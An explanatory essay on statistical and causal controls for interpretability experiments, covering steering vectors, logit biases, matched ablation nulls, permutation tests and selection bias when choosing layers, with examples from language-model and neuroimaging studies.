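Random vectors sometimes change the output too. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) steered a reasoning model towards backtracking, or abandoning one line of thought for another, often with the word "Wait". Gaussian noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, though their vector worked much better. Only the effect beyond that of noise counts as specific to the vector.

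A vector that only promotes the answer word will easily outperform a random vector, though, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, including the output direction. Wu and colleagues measured an average cosine of about 0.013 between random vectors and the output direction, compared with 0.12 to 0.24 for their steering vectors in instruction-tuned models.

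A much better comparison is to add the output direction at the same layer, scaled to the length of the steering vector. If this switches as many answers as the steering vector does, the steering result is not evidence that anything beyond the answer's score has changed. If the steering vector switches more, something other than a direct push on the answer's score must be contributing.

An experimenter can also remove the output direction $d$ from the steering vector, using the same projection that amnesic probing applies to activations, and steer with the remainder. The remainder should first be rescaled to the original length, so that a shorter vector can't explain a weaker effect. The direction $d$ should include the learned gains of the final normalisation. In Gemma 3 4B, the raw unembedding row for a tool name has a cosine of only 0.81 with the direction that sets that token's score.

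Wu and colleagues ran all of these conditions at eight depths in three models. The table gives the number of switched pairs out of 210 at the last layer and at one middle layer per model. (They picked the middle layer where steering had the largest lead over the output direction, using the same requests.)

| Model and layer | Steering vector | Output part removed | Output direction alone | Random vector |
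|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 20 | 92 | 93 | 22 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, last layer | 119 | 0 | 136 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 4B, layer 24 | 125 | 113 | 49 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 4B, last layer | 150 | 3 | 165 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 53 | 51 | 9 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last layer | 125 | 0 | 159 | 2 |

(For the output direction the total is 198, because the difference between two "get" names is zero.)

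At the last layer, the output direction switches more pairs than the steering vector, and the steering vector has no effect without its output part. At the middle layers, the steering vector switches more pairs. A stricter version of the test removed the output directions of all fifteen tools. At the middle layers, 92% to 100% of the switches still occurred, while at the last layer at most 2 of the 210 pairs switched. The change can be quick. In Gemma, the output direction already switched more pairs than the steering vector three layers after layer 20.

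The result depends on which directions the experimenter removes. In a smaller run with 30 pairs, Wu and colleagues removed only the target tool's output direction from the steering vector, and last-layer steering still switched 30% of pairs in Gemma and 20% in Llama. The remaining vector could still help the target win by lowering the original tool's score. When they removed the output directions of every listed tool, both rates fell to zero.

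A quick check is to multiply the steering vector by the unembedding matrix and see which tokens it favours, which needs no further runs of the model. Ward and colleagues did this with their backtracking vector, which they had computed at layer 10 of the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, from tokens shortly before the reasoning model backtracked. The vector didn't project appreciably onto tokens containing "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, but they steered less well. The check has a small gap because the researchers measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm" but didn't check the projection onto "hmm".

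A low projection onto the output direction is weaker evidence against a direct push than it looks. At Gemma's last layer, the average cosine between the steering vector and the output direction was only 0.13 on a version of the list with renamed tools, but removing that small component cut the number of switches from 187 to 1. A component can account for very little of a vector's length and nearly all of its effect, so the removal experiment is worth running where possible. Another result from Ward and colleagues is better evidence against a direct push. Their vector did not make the base model backtrack, although a direct push towards "Wait" should have made that word more likely there too.

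### A plain logit bias

A logit bias adds a constant to the answer token's score and leaves every activation unchanged. Apart from normalisation, this is nearly the same as adding the token's output direction at the last layer. Running it separately shows how much of the steered behaviour would follow from raising that score alone.

| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
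| Steering, last layer | 120 | 148 | 126 |
| Bias of 10 on the first token | 3 | 31 | 99 |
| Bias of 20 on the first token | 57 | 136 | 159 |
| First token written outright | 137 | 165 | 159 |
| Steering, middle layer | 91 | 122 | 54 |

These counts from Wu and colleagues are again out of 210 pairs. In every model, writing the target's first token into the output worked on more pairs than last-layer steering did, and steering worked on at most one pair where writing the token failed. Steering is therefore a more complicated and less effective way to make a model call a chosen tool.

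The comparison is fair only if the bias is large enough. On Gemma, a bias of 10 produced 3 switches, while steering produced 120. Someone who tried only that bias might have concluded that steering did something a bias could not.

After steering successfully switched the tool, some models filled in arguments that suited the new one. Forcing the tool's name also explains this behaviour, because the models adapted their arguments in a similar way when the researchers simply supplied the name. The adapted arguments therefore don't show that steering changed the model's whole plan.

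### How later layers can promote an answer indirectly

Removing the output direction from the steering vector blocks the vector's direct path to the logits, but a later layer can still read what is left of the vector and write along the output direction.

Take the earlier example, with $d = (1,-1,0)$ and $h = (0,3,5)$, so that the logit difference is −3 and the model answers B. The steering vector is $(0,0,4)$. It is perpendicular to $d$, so the removal changes nothing. Now suppose a neuron in the next layer takes the amount by which the third coordinate exceeds 5 and writes that amount times $d$. Then

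$$(0,3,5) \;\to\; (0,3,9) \;\to\; (4,-1,9), \qquad d\cdot h = 5,$$

and the model answers A. The third coordinate might stand for a different rule, in which case steering has changed the computation. It might equally be an early signal to say the word A, and then the vector is still a push on the answer that takes one more step to arrive. The removal test gives the same result in both cases.

Removing more of the steering vector won't show whether it changed the computation or only pushed on the answer tokens. A small vector added at layer $\ell$ affects the logit difference only through its component along the gradient of that difference with respect to $h_\ell$, which accounts for every later layer. Projecting out the gradient would therefore remove the effect of any small steering vector, including one that changed the model's understanding of the task. A better test is to replace the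 answer word with another that has the same meaning.

Wu and colleagues did this by renaming the tools. They tested the vectors from the original list on a list of synonyms, such as "mail" for "send_email", where each new name began with a different token from the old one. If a vector worked only by promoting the old name, it shouldn't produce the new one. At the middle layers, the old vectors produced the new name in 44 pairs in Gemma, 13 in Qwen and 27 in Llama, compared with 2, 1 and 4 for random vectors. Vectors rebuilt on the new list produced it in 126, 132 and 60.

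The share of the effect that carries over to a new name ranges from about a tenth in Qwen to nearly half in Llama. Even this share is ambiguous, because a signal that favours email-related words would promote both "mail" and "send_email". The rest of the effect seems to depend on the names, and indirect promotion of the name is one explanation.

Tools whose names share a first token provide a further test. An edit at a middle layer can influence later tokens directly, unlike an edit after the last layer. If the vector changed which tool the model had selected, the model could write the shared beginning and then the rest of the new tool's name. Wu and colleagues replaced all the names with "tool_00" to "tool_14" and steered once, at the last prompt token. In the three models, the middle-layer vectors produced the target in 4, 3 and 0 of 210 pairs, and random vectors did so in 1, 2 and 0. With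 the four "get" tools and the main set of held-out requests, no pair switched at any of the eight depths.

This makes me doubt the stronger interpretation of the middle-layer result. The vectors clearly have an effect there that the output direction can't produce, but most of it seems to concern the next word. Alternatively, the vectors may really change the choice, and the model may undo that change by using the request again when it has to finish the name. Consistent with this, steering at the last shared token, with vectors computed at that token, did separate the numbered tools at the middle layers in 50 to 57 of 210 pairs.

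Steering also doesn't show whether the models use this direction when nobody intervenes. To test this, Wu and colleagues took pairs of requests for different tools and patched in either the whole difference between their activations or only the part along the steering direction. They looked at the 29 layers, across five models, where the whole patch recovered at least 0.2 of the logit difference. The part along the steering direction had 30% to 84% of the whole patch's effect, and random vectors had much less effect. So the models' own activations differ along this direction in a way that affects the choice of tool, though other directions contribute too.

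### Tasks the model already solves with the same labels

When the possible answers are fixed labels, such as "true" and "false", an experimenter can test whether the vector pushes the model towards one label. If the suspected push is towards "true", the experimenter can apply the vector to questions that the model already correctly answers "false". Such a push will create errors on those questions.

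Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, applied this test to an apparently complete repair of a reasoning failure. The task was to classify whether one statement entails or contradicts another, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct almost always output "entailment". It correctly labeled "Alice is a friend of Bob" as entailing "Bob is a friend of Alice", but it also labeled "Alice is married to Bob" as entailing "Alice is married to Alice". Its accuracy was at least 99.7% on the two families of rules where the answer is entailment and zero on the two where it is contradiction.

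The researchers built a steering vector from successes minus failures and added it at layer 13 of 16. When they applied it only to the contradiction rules, accuracy on those rules rose to 100%, and accuracy on the other rules stayed the same because they weren't steered. A program that always printed "contradiction" would have done as well, and a plain logit bias switched on for the same questions also scored 100%.

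They then applied the vector to 500 questions about the entailment rules. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and all 298 errors were wrong answers of "contradiction". General damage to the model would probably have produced more varied errors. Adding the vector only at the label token reproduced the full recovery, while adding it only during the written reasoning before the label recovered nothing. Together these results make a good case that this vector, at this strength, mostly pushed the model toward the label "contradiction".

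These results don't show that steering cannot repair reasoning, because the way the vector was built made it very likely to push the model toward a label. The unaided model never answered "contradiction" correctly, so the successes came from prompts that included worked examples, according to an appendix. Every success ended in "contradiction" and every failure in "entailment", so the difference between their averages had to contain the difference between the labels, along with whatever the worked examples added. A fairer attempt would contrast right and wrong answers that have the same label. Among the 18 models in the study, Qwen-3.5-4B would have allowed this, since it gave both labels and was often right and often wrong with each.

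Several of the supporting results are also weaker than Yuan and Vlachos suggest:

- The text says that no steering strength restores the contradiction answers without destroying the entailment ones. The reported sweep lists 100% accuracy on the source task at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and 68.3% at the chosen strength of 1.5. If those figures cover both labels, a weaker vector did exactly what a repair would do. Separate accuracies for each label at each strength would resolve this.
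- A vector computed after shuffling the success and failure labels also scored 100% on contradiction questions. The researchers explain that it still pointed along the label direction. But shuffling gives both groups the same mixture on average, so the sign of any remaining label difference should be random, and about half of such vectors should push towards "entailment".
- The researchers call the vector collinear with the difference between the labels' unembedding rows, but they leave measuring that cosine to future work. They also didn't remove the output direction, and they steered at only two layers, 2 and 13, which is too few to say that late layers are special.

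The second model in the audit, Qwen-3.5-9B-Instruct, could not serve as a test because the protocol requires at least 95% accuracy on the solved rules and Qwen had 45.2%. Its vector pushed towards "entailment" and raised accuracy to 74.2%. Since "entailment" was the correct answer to every question, a label push and a real improvement would both raise accuracy. Yuan and Vlachos acknowledge that Qwen misses the threshold and present it only as a comparison.

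The protocol also classifies an intervention as a repair of the reasoning circuit if accuracy on the solved rules stays at 95% or more. I disagree, because a constant bias can pass this test. Suppose the logit of "contradiction" minus that of "entailment" is −6 on the solved questions and −1 on the failed ones. A bias of +3 changes these to −3 and +2, which makes every answer correct. The model already distinguished the two kinds of question but had its threshold in the wrong place.

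Sweeping the logit bias gives a better standard for judging steering. Each bias gives a pair of accuracies, one on questions whose answer is "contradiction" and one on questions whose answer is "entailment". These pairs form a curve, because a larger bias raises accuracy on one label and lowers it on the other. If steering reaches a pair above this curve, it has made the model better at telling the two kinds of question apart, which no constant bias can do.

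Steering can raise accuracy on one answer and lower it equally on another, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. On CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships, the Llama model scored 50% both before and after steering, but it went from always answering "entailment" to always answering "contradiction".

A different model in the study shows that a push on the output can also let a model give correct answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B scored zero on CLUTRR because its replies didn't contain a readable label, and steering raised this to 100%. Each of the two labels was correct for half the questions, so a constant label would have scored 50%. This counts against Yuan and Vlachos's explanation that the vector forced out a label that happened to be correct. It seems more likely that the vector fixed the format and the model then gave answers it could already work out, though accuracy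 before steering was still only 12% when the replies were scored more leniently.

### Unrelated questions with the same answer format

The last control for steering is to ask questions about a different subject that have the same answer format. It matters most when the evidence is that a model outputs "yes".

In the Anthropic study *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added vectors for concepts such as "dust" or "poetry" to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 said it did before writing the concept's name, and then named it correctly, in about 20% of trials. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

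The vectors might have just made "yes" more likely. To test this, Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and the model did not say yes more often. Random vectors needed a much larger norm before the model reported anything, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

Lindsey also tested whether the vector could promote a claim of detection indirectly. A vector for "dust" makes the model tend to talk about dust, and claiming to detect a thought about dust is an easy way to do so. In a variant of the prompt, the model was told to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could mention dust without claiming a detection. The detection rate was 18% over 50 trials, close to the rate with the original prompt.

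The yes-or-no control may miss a push on the answer tokens if the unrelated questions are too easy. A push that raises the probability of "yes" from 20% to 65% would raise a probability of 0.01% to only 0.07%. If the model is certain that humans can't breathe underwater, even a substantial push will not noticeably change its answers. The model should be about as unsure of the control questions as it is of the questions being tested, or the experimenter should compare logits instead of answers.

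*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a pattern that fits this concern. Injection moved the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with an obvious answer, but by up to 25.8 points on confusing questions, which have a definite answer that the model often gets wrong. The largest shift on an introspection question was 39.1 points, but under several conditions the probability shifted more on confusing questions than on introspection questions.

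In the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, a general push towards "yes" accounts for all of the apparent introspection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) compared logits over 40 combinations of layer and strength, and found that "yes" rose relative to "no" by almost the same amount for the introspection question as for factual questions whose answer is no. The correlation was 0.999, and the average difference was −0.006 logits.

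Larger models behave differently. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 20 unrelated questions. Steering rarely produced a "yes", and the intermediate layers showed that steering favoured "no" on these questions, so the null result wasn't only due to the model being too certain of its answer for steering to change it.

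Lederman and Mahowald then asked false questions phrased much more like the original question. At layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen claimed to have hands it could feel in 29% of trials, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. They still found layers where detection of the model's own injections exceeded all of these controls, but the gap was smaller than with the unrelated questions alone. The false claims show that a vector can make "yes" more likely in one type of conversation without making it more likely in every type.

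Researchers can often design the question so that a bias toward one answer doesn't improve the model's score. Hahami and colleagues showed the model several numbered sentences, injected a vector at the tokens of one and asked for its number. They moved the injection through all the positions, so a preference for "yes", or for a particular number, couldn't help. At the best layer and strength, Llama-8B found the right one of five sentences about 88% of the time. With ten sentences, its accuracy averaged over layers and strengths was only 16.8%, compared with 10% for guessing. This design rules out a fixed push on the answer as the explanation, but a model could succeed just because the injected sentence attracts more attention.

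### A matched control for ablations

Ablation results are also ambiguous. If accuracy falls when we replace a component's output with its average, the network may depend on what the component computed, or any disturbance of that size at that point might lower accuracy.

Replacing an output $x$ by its average $\bar x$ is the same as adding $\Delta = \bar x - x$ to the residual stream. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) compares this with adding $\Pi\Delta$, where $\Pi$ is a fixed permutation of the coordinates. The shuffled disturbance has the same length and enters at the same place, but has no particular relation to what the component computed. Only the difference between the damage caused by $\Delta$ and by $\Pi\Delta$ is evidence about the content of the output.

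The experiments tested image classifiers on 50,000 images. MambaVision combines attention with Mamba blocks, a recurrent alternative to attention. Ablating a single block in the smallest MambaVision model lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 percentage points, and the shuffled disturbance did almost the same damage. The difference between the two, averaged over blocks, was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to 0.016. In some layers of DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled disturbance, so the method can detect when a block's content matters.

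MambaVision's difference is small partly because there was little damage to explain. The damage averaged 0.34 points per block, compared with 2.1 in DeiT-Small. Relative to total damage, content affected accuracy about as much as it did in Swin-T, which, like DeiT-Small, is an attention-only classifier.

Shuffling can do more harm than the ablation it is meant to match, perhaps because it can move large values into coordinates that are normally small. In DeiT-Small's first layer, shuffling caused a drop of 10.1 points and the real ablation a drop of only 1.4. Kousar and Zia also flipped the signs of randomly chosen coordinates, which keeps every magnitude in place but leaves about half of the real disturbance intact. A single shuffle can also give a misleading estimate. For one block in Swin-T, the estimated effect of content was 1.65 points with one shuffle and 0.32 when they averaged over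 ten.

Testing components one at a time would have missed the largest effect in the study. Ablating all six attention blocks of the small MambaVision together reduced performance by 20.6 points. Shuffled disturbances reduced it by 7.8 points, even when every block in a stage used the same shuffle so that their disturbances still reinforced one another. The network depends heavily on the content of these blocks, but it can do without any one of them.

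In a language model, a component near the output can pass this test just by writing along the output direction. Ablating it removes its direct contribution to the answer's score, while the shuffled disturbance points in a different direction and leaves most of that contribution in place. To check whether ablation removes anything else, the experimenter can ablate only the part of the component's output perpendicular to the output direction, and shuffle that part for the comparison.

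## Choosing the layer or component without reusing the evidence

Researchers usually choose the layer or component for these controls by running the intervention at every layer, or on every attention head, and keeping the one with the largest effect. If they then report that same effect as evidence for their choice, the estimate may be too high because it was the largest of many noisy ones, and the layer may have had the largest effect only because of its position in the network. Testing the chosen layer on new prompts corrects for the noise but not for the effect of position.

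### How much the best of 32 layers gains from noise

A patched network gives the same output whenever it runs on the same prompts, so the noise comes from the choice of prompts. A patch might raise the logit difference for one pair of landmarks and lower it for another. The average over a few dozen pairs will differ from the average over all the pairs the researcher could have written, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference.

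Suppose patching has no true effect at any of 32 layers and each layer's estimate has a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are normal and independent between layers, the best estimate is 0.05 times the largest of 32 standard normal draws. Biau (2026), in *The Random Analyst*, uses the exact distribution of such a maximum,

$$P(M_L \le x) = \Phi(x)^L,$$

where $L$ is the number of candidates and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. For $L = 32$ the average of $M_L$ is 2.07, so the best layer shows an effect of about 0.10 on average. A single layer fixed in advance would need an estimate of 0.082 to be significant at the 5% level (one-sided), and the best of 32 exceeds that 81% of the time.

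The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 0.07 for 8 layers to about 0.16 for 1,024 attention heads. But every setting the researcher tried counts as a candidate, so testing 32 layers at five steering strengths and three token positions gives 480 candidates, with a bias of about 0.15 if they are independent.

Reporting the layer with the highest estimated effect overstates that effect more when many layers have similar true effects than when one stands out. If one layer has a true effect of 0.30 and the rest have none, that layer nearly always has the highest estimate, and the estimate is about right. If ten layers all have a true effect of 0.30, the highest of their estimates averages about 0.38.

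Real layers are not independent, which reduces the bias. Researchers use the same prompts at every layer, and the residual stream after layer 16 is the stream after layer 15 plus one update. If every pair of layers has error correlation $r$, each error consists of a part common to all layers and a part of its own. The common part moves the whole curve up or down without affecting which layer comes first, so the bias is

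$$0.05 \times 2.07 \times \sqrt{1-r}.$$

With $r = 0.9$, this is 0.03 instead of 0.10. Biau proves a general version in which the bias depends on how much the candidates' errors differ, not just on the number of candidates.

Repeating the whole search on new prompts doesn't expose the bias. In the example with independent layers, a second team would again find a best effect of about 0.10, and its result would vary only half as much as an estimate for one fixed layer. But the two teams would choose the same layer only once in 32 attempts. When a replication reports a similar effect, the first thing to check is whether it chose the same layer or component.

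### A bias that more data does not remove

Now suppose the researcher has unlimited prompts, so every estimate is exact. The table splits a steering vector's effect on the logit difference into the part that works through later computation and the direct push along the output direction. The numbers are invented for a 32-layer model, and treating the two parts as additive is a simplification.

| Layer | Through the mechanism | Direct push on the output | Total |
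|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 24 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 32 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Ranking by total effect selects layer 32, where the model does no further computation with what the vector changes. Held-out prompts give the same total effect, 3.0, because that figure is correct. But layer 16, which ranks third, is the one to examine to find where the model computes the answer.

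Biau's analysis shows why fresh data can't help here. It proves that fresh data leads to the right answer when every candidate, if fixed in advance, would converge to the same target value. But the four layers in the table converge to four different values, and the largest is not the one the researcher wants to know about.

The tool-calling results of Wu and colleagues show the same pattern. Steering switched more choices at the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B than at the middle layer, but only the middle-layer effect remained after the output part was removed.

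A search that patches the one token in which two prompts differ favours the earliest layers, because patching that token at the start of the network is guaranteed to work. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* warns that an analysis can be circular by rediscovering what was already known, as well as by fitting noise. A search that ends at the last layer is circular in the first way, because its success follows from the network's known architecture.

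### Double dipping in brain imaging

The noise problem caused a public dispute in neuroimaging in 2009. Functional MRI measures a signal related to blood oxygen in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Several studies had reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and scores for traits such as anxiety. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) argued in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* that such values were implausible because neither measurement is reliable enough to produce them. With typical reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, even a perfect underlying relationship should produce a correlation of only about 0.75.

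Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 papers how they had chosen their voxels, and 53 replied. In 28 of these papers, the researchers had searched for voxels that correlated with the trait and then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Vul and colleagues simulated this procedure on pure noise, with ten subjects and 10,000 voxels, and kept the voxels whose positive correlation was significant at the 1% level. With ten subjects, that requires a correlation above 0.7, so the selected voxels were bound to show a high correlation and produced convincing scatter plots.

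In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues called using one dataset for both selection and analysis "double dipping". According to Begley, in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer*, they found it in 57 of the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals had published the year before.

Critics of Vul and colleagues objected to the stronger suggestion that many of the correlations were spurious. *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) defended whole-brain regression as a valid single-step way to find regions with reliable correlations. Both sides can be right, because an effect can be real and still be smaller than reported. A threshold corrected for the number of voxels limits how often noise alone passes, but real effects are more likely to pass when noise has exaggerated them.

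In *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, Yarkoni (2009) accepted that the correlations were inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. In the 32-layer example, for instance, correcting the 5% level for 32 tests raises the threshold to about 0.15, so a layer whose true effect is 0.10 passes only when its estimate is at least 1.5 times the true effect. With 25 times as many prompts, the standard error falls to 0.01 and the threshold to 0.03, so the layer passes almost every time and the exaggeration nearly disappears. Interpretability researchers can often do this, since running another thousand prompts usually costs far less than another thousand brain scans.

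### What noise can reach among 1,024 heads

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, ran a search of this kind on Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads, to test whether the model places demographic groups closer together when their real opinions are more alike. For each pair of groups, Robbani measured the distance between their answers in Pew Research Center surveys and the distance between the model's vectors for them at a given head. The head's score was the correlation between the two sets of distances. Robbani defined the groups in six ways, such as by age and party, and for groups defined by race and religion the best head scored 0.45.

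To find out how high the best head could score by chance, Robbani shuffled the group labels in the survey data, recomputed the scores of all 1,024 heads and kept the highest. Over 2,000 shuffles, the 95th percentile of this highest score was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on how the groups were defined. The best of 1,024 heads can therefore reach 0.4 by chance, although that score would be impressive for a head chosen in advance.

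The best real heads exceeded the noise level in all six cases, with a p-value of 0.016 for race and religion. So some relationship existed there, but it was weaker than 0.45. When Robbani chose the head using three prompt wordings and scored it on a fourth, the result was 0.32. Choosing on half the groups and scoring on the other half gave 0.21.

The repeated splits also show whether the data support naming a particular head. For religion and party, head 16 in layer 11 came first in 87 of 200 splits. For race and religion, no head came first in more than 22 splits, so a researcher could reasonably report that some heads reflect the survey structure for race and religion, but not which head reflects it best.

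### A permutation test for a patching sweep

These scores describe the model's vectors but don't show that its answers depend on them. Robbani tested for this dependence by patching, using 12 pairs of donor and recipient groups for each way of defining the groups, and 20 survey questions per pair. Each patch replaced the outputs of all 32 heads in one layer at the token that stated the recipient's identity with the donor's outputs. Robbani then measured how far the predicted answers moved towards the donor group's real answers. The experiment tested all 32 layers and used a patch at a randomly chosen layer as the control.

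A max-statistic permutation test accounts for the search by comparing the best layer with the best layer in data where any effect is due to chance:

1. For each pair and layer, average the shift over the 20 questions and subtract the control's.
2. At each layer, divide the mean of the 12 averages by its standard error to get a t statistic. Keep the largest of the 32.
3. Give each pair a plus or a minus sign and multiply its values at all 32 layers by that sign. If patching has no effect, positive and negative shifts are equally likely, so the flipped data are as plausible as the real data.
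4. Recompute the 32 t statistics and keep the largest.
5. Repeat for all $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ combinations of signs. The p-value is the share of combinations whose largest t is at least as large as the real one.

Using one sign for all of a pair's layers preserves the correlation between layers. Giving each layer its own sign would treat the layers as independent, which would usually make the test too strict. The procedure reuses the stored results, so it needs no further runs of the model.

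The test must flip whole pairs, because the 20 questions within a pair share the same two groups and aren't independent evidence. Robbani reports both versions:

| Groups defined by | Best layer, 240 questions as independent | Best layer, 12 pairs as units | Layer 11, fixed beforehand, 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and ideology | layer 11, p = 0.0005 | layer 11, p = 0.066 | p = 0.002 |
| Race and religion | layer 1, p = 0.0005 | layer 8, p = 0.12 | p = 0.27 |
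| Age and party | layer 15, p = 0.015 | layer 14, p = 0.27 | p = 0.022 |
| Religion and party | layer 8, p = 0.036 | layer 8, p = 0.21 | p = 0.15 |
| Education and income | layer 9, p = 0.14 | layer 15, p = 0.82 | p = 0.23 |
| Race and party | layer 14, p = 0.18 | layer 4, p = 0.52 | p = 0.11 |

Four of the six searches look successful when each question is treated as independent, but none does when each pair is treated as one unit. The best layer also changes in four cases.

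Robbani says that reporting only the average effects would have produced three wrong localizations. For religion and party, the largest shifts were at layers 11 and 12, but only layer 8 passed the question-level test. For race and religion, the largest were at layers 7 and 10 (0.0030 and 0.0026), while layer 1 passed with a smaller but steadier shift of 0.0010. Education and income had the largest shift in the study, but no layer passed. The correction prevented these three errors, but layers 8 and 1 are not safe replacements, because neither result passes the pair-level test. The sweep by itself doesn't justify naming a layer for any of the six.

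A permutation test does not control for the position effect. If a researcher patches the final vector at the last position and measures the change from the unpatched run, the donor's answer gains in every pair, and the p-value is about as small as the test allows. The null hypothesis is that patching does nothing, which is obviously false for the final vector. To test for anything more, the researcher has to subtract the effect of a control with the same advantage, such as a push of equal size along the output direction at the same layer.

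### Fixing the layer beforehand

The results for race and ideology show how much searching across layers weakens the evidence. Layer 11 had a t statistic of 3.22 in both pair-level columns. The p-value is 0.066 if layer 11 was picked as the strongest of 32 layers, but 0.002 if it was the only layer tested. The lower p-value remains significant after correction for the 12 fixed-layer tests that Robbani ran. The effect is small, at about 2% of the model's total error in predicting survey answers.

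Robbani could choose layer 11 before any patching for race and ideology because head 16 in that layer had already scored well across all six ways of defining the groups. The patching results therefore didn't influence the choice. Robbani acknowledges that the head's own scores aren't a test of a prior hypothesis, since the head first attracted attention by recurring in the lists of top heads.

The main risk of fixing the layer is missing the effect. An earlier study of another model may not help, because equivalent components can be at very different depths. Mistral's head is about a third of the way up, but Robbani found the most similar head in Qwen3-8B in layer 33 of 36. Anyone who had fixed the layer in Qwen3-8B by matching Mistral's relative depth would have missed it.

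### Separate data for choosing and for measuring

A researcher with no prior guess about the layer can split the data, choose the layer on one part and report its effect on the other. An even split raises the standard error in each half from 0.05 to 0.07. A nested split avoids most of this loss of precision. With five parts, the researcher chooses the layer using four, measures its effect on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served once as the test. The average of the five measurements uses all the data, but it estimates the effect of the whole procedure of searching and choosing. If the rounds choose different layers, the average is not the effect of any one layer.

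Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured what happens without a split. They trained linear probes at every stage of six networks that process recordings of the brain's electrical activity. These are probes, not interventions, but the selection problem is the same. Across 36 combinations of network, dataset and initialisation, they compared the best test score at any stage with the test score of the stage that did best on separate validation data:

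$$\pi = \max_s M^{\text{test}}_s - M^{\text{test}}_{\hat s}, \qquad \hat s = \arg\max_s M^{\text{val}}_s.$$

On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference $\pi$ averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191 in one case. In 9 of the 36 combinations, an intermediate stage seemed to beat the output stage when the researchers chose the stage on test data, but did worse than the output stage when they chose it on validation data. In the largest reversal they describe, an advantage of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139.

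However, not all of $\pi$ is inflation. It can never be negative, and it also rises when noise in the validation data leads to a poor choice of stage. One of the three datasets had only four test subjects, so real differences between the people in the validation and test sets may also account for some of $\pi$.

An intermediate stage kept its advantage after validation selection in 11 combinations. The largest advantage, 0.202, was in the researchers' own model, but the same architecture with random weights had nearly the same curve. The peak would have appeared on any new data, but it came from the architecture, not from anything the network had learned. Running the sweep on an untrained copy is therefore a useful check for position effects, which a data split can't detect.

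A split works only if the two parts don't share the source of the noise. Robbani's 240 questions should be split by pair, and prompts built from a few templates should be split by template. The choice of donors can matter as much as the choice of prompts. Mazaheri's effects at layers 39 and 42 overlapped across the three pairings of donors and recipients, so the pairing alone could determine which layer ranks first. The test part stays independent only as long as the researcher doesn't use it to make further choices.

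### Choosing by a different measurement

Another option is to choose the layer by one measurement and report a different one as evidence. This reduces selection noise only if the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. A simulation published by the MRC CBU, a brain research centre in Cambridge, selected a brain region by the difference between conditions A and D. The same data then showed a significant difference between A and B, although the simulation had set that difference to zero. Both comparisons include A, so noise that raised A affected both. The same thing would happen if someone chose a layer by the probability of "Paris" and then reported the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" on the same prompts.

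Wu and colleagues chose middle layers by steering's lead over the output direction, which removes most of the advantage of being near the output. They used the same requests to choose the layers and to report the counts, so some selection bias remains. In Gemma, the lead was 70 pairs out of about 200. If the pairs were independent, choosing the best of eight depths would add at most about 12 pairs to the lead. The pairs aren't independent, because they all come from 15 tools, but even two or three times that bias would leave a clear lead.

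A cruder approach is to exclude the last layers from the search, but the right cut-off depends on the model. In the invented example, dropping the last fifth of the layers removes layer 32 but then ranks layer 24 first, where most of the effect is still a push on the output. The same cut-off in Gemma 3 4B would keep layer 23 of 34, where the output direction had already overtaken the steering vector.

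Choosing a component by how clearly it represents something avoids both problems, but the model may not use that component. Head 16 in layer 11 of Mistral scored well in all six of Robbani's comparisons. In the three cases tested, patching it alone never moved the answers significantly toward the donor group's real answers. For race and religion it moved them away, and it did worse than a random head in all 12 pairs.

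### Showing the whole curve

Publishing the result for every layer requires no new experiments, and Jeon and colleagues recommend it for layer-wise probes. Readers can then see whether the reported layer is a sharp peak, part of a plateau or the end of a steady rise towards the output. A plot of these results is most useful if it also shows the threshold for the max-statistic test. To find this threshold, researchers take the largest value across layers in each permutation and compute the 95th percentile of those values. Any layer above it passes the test.

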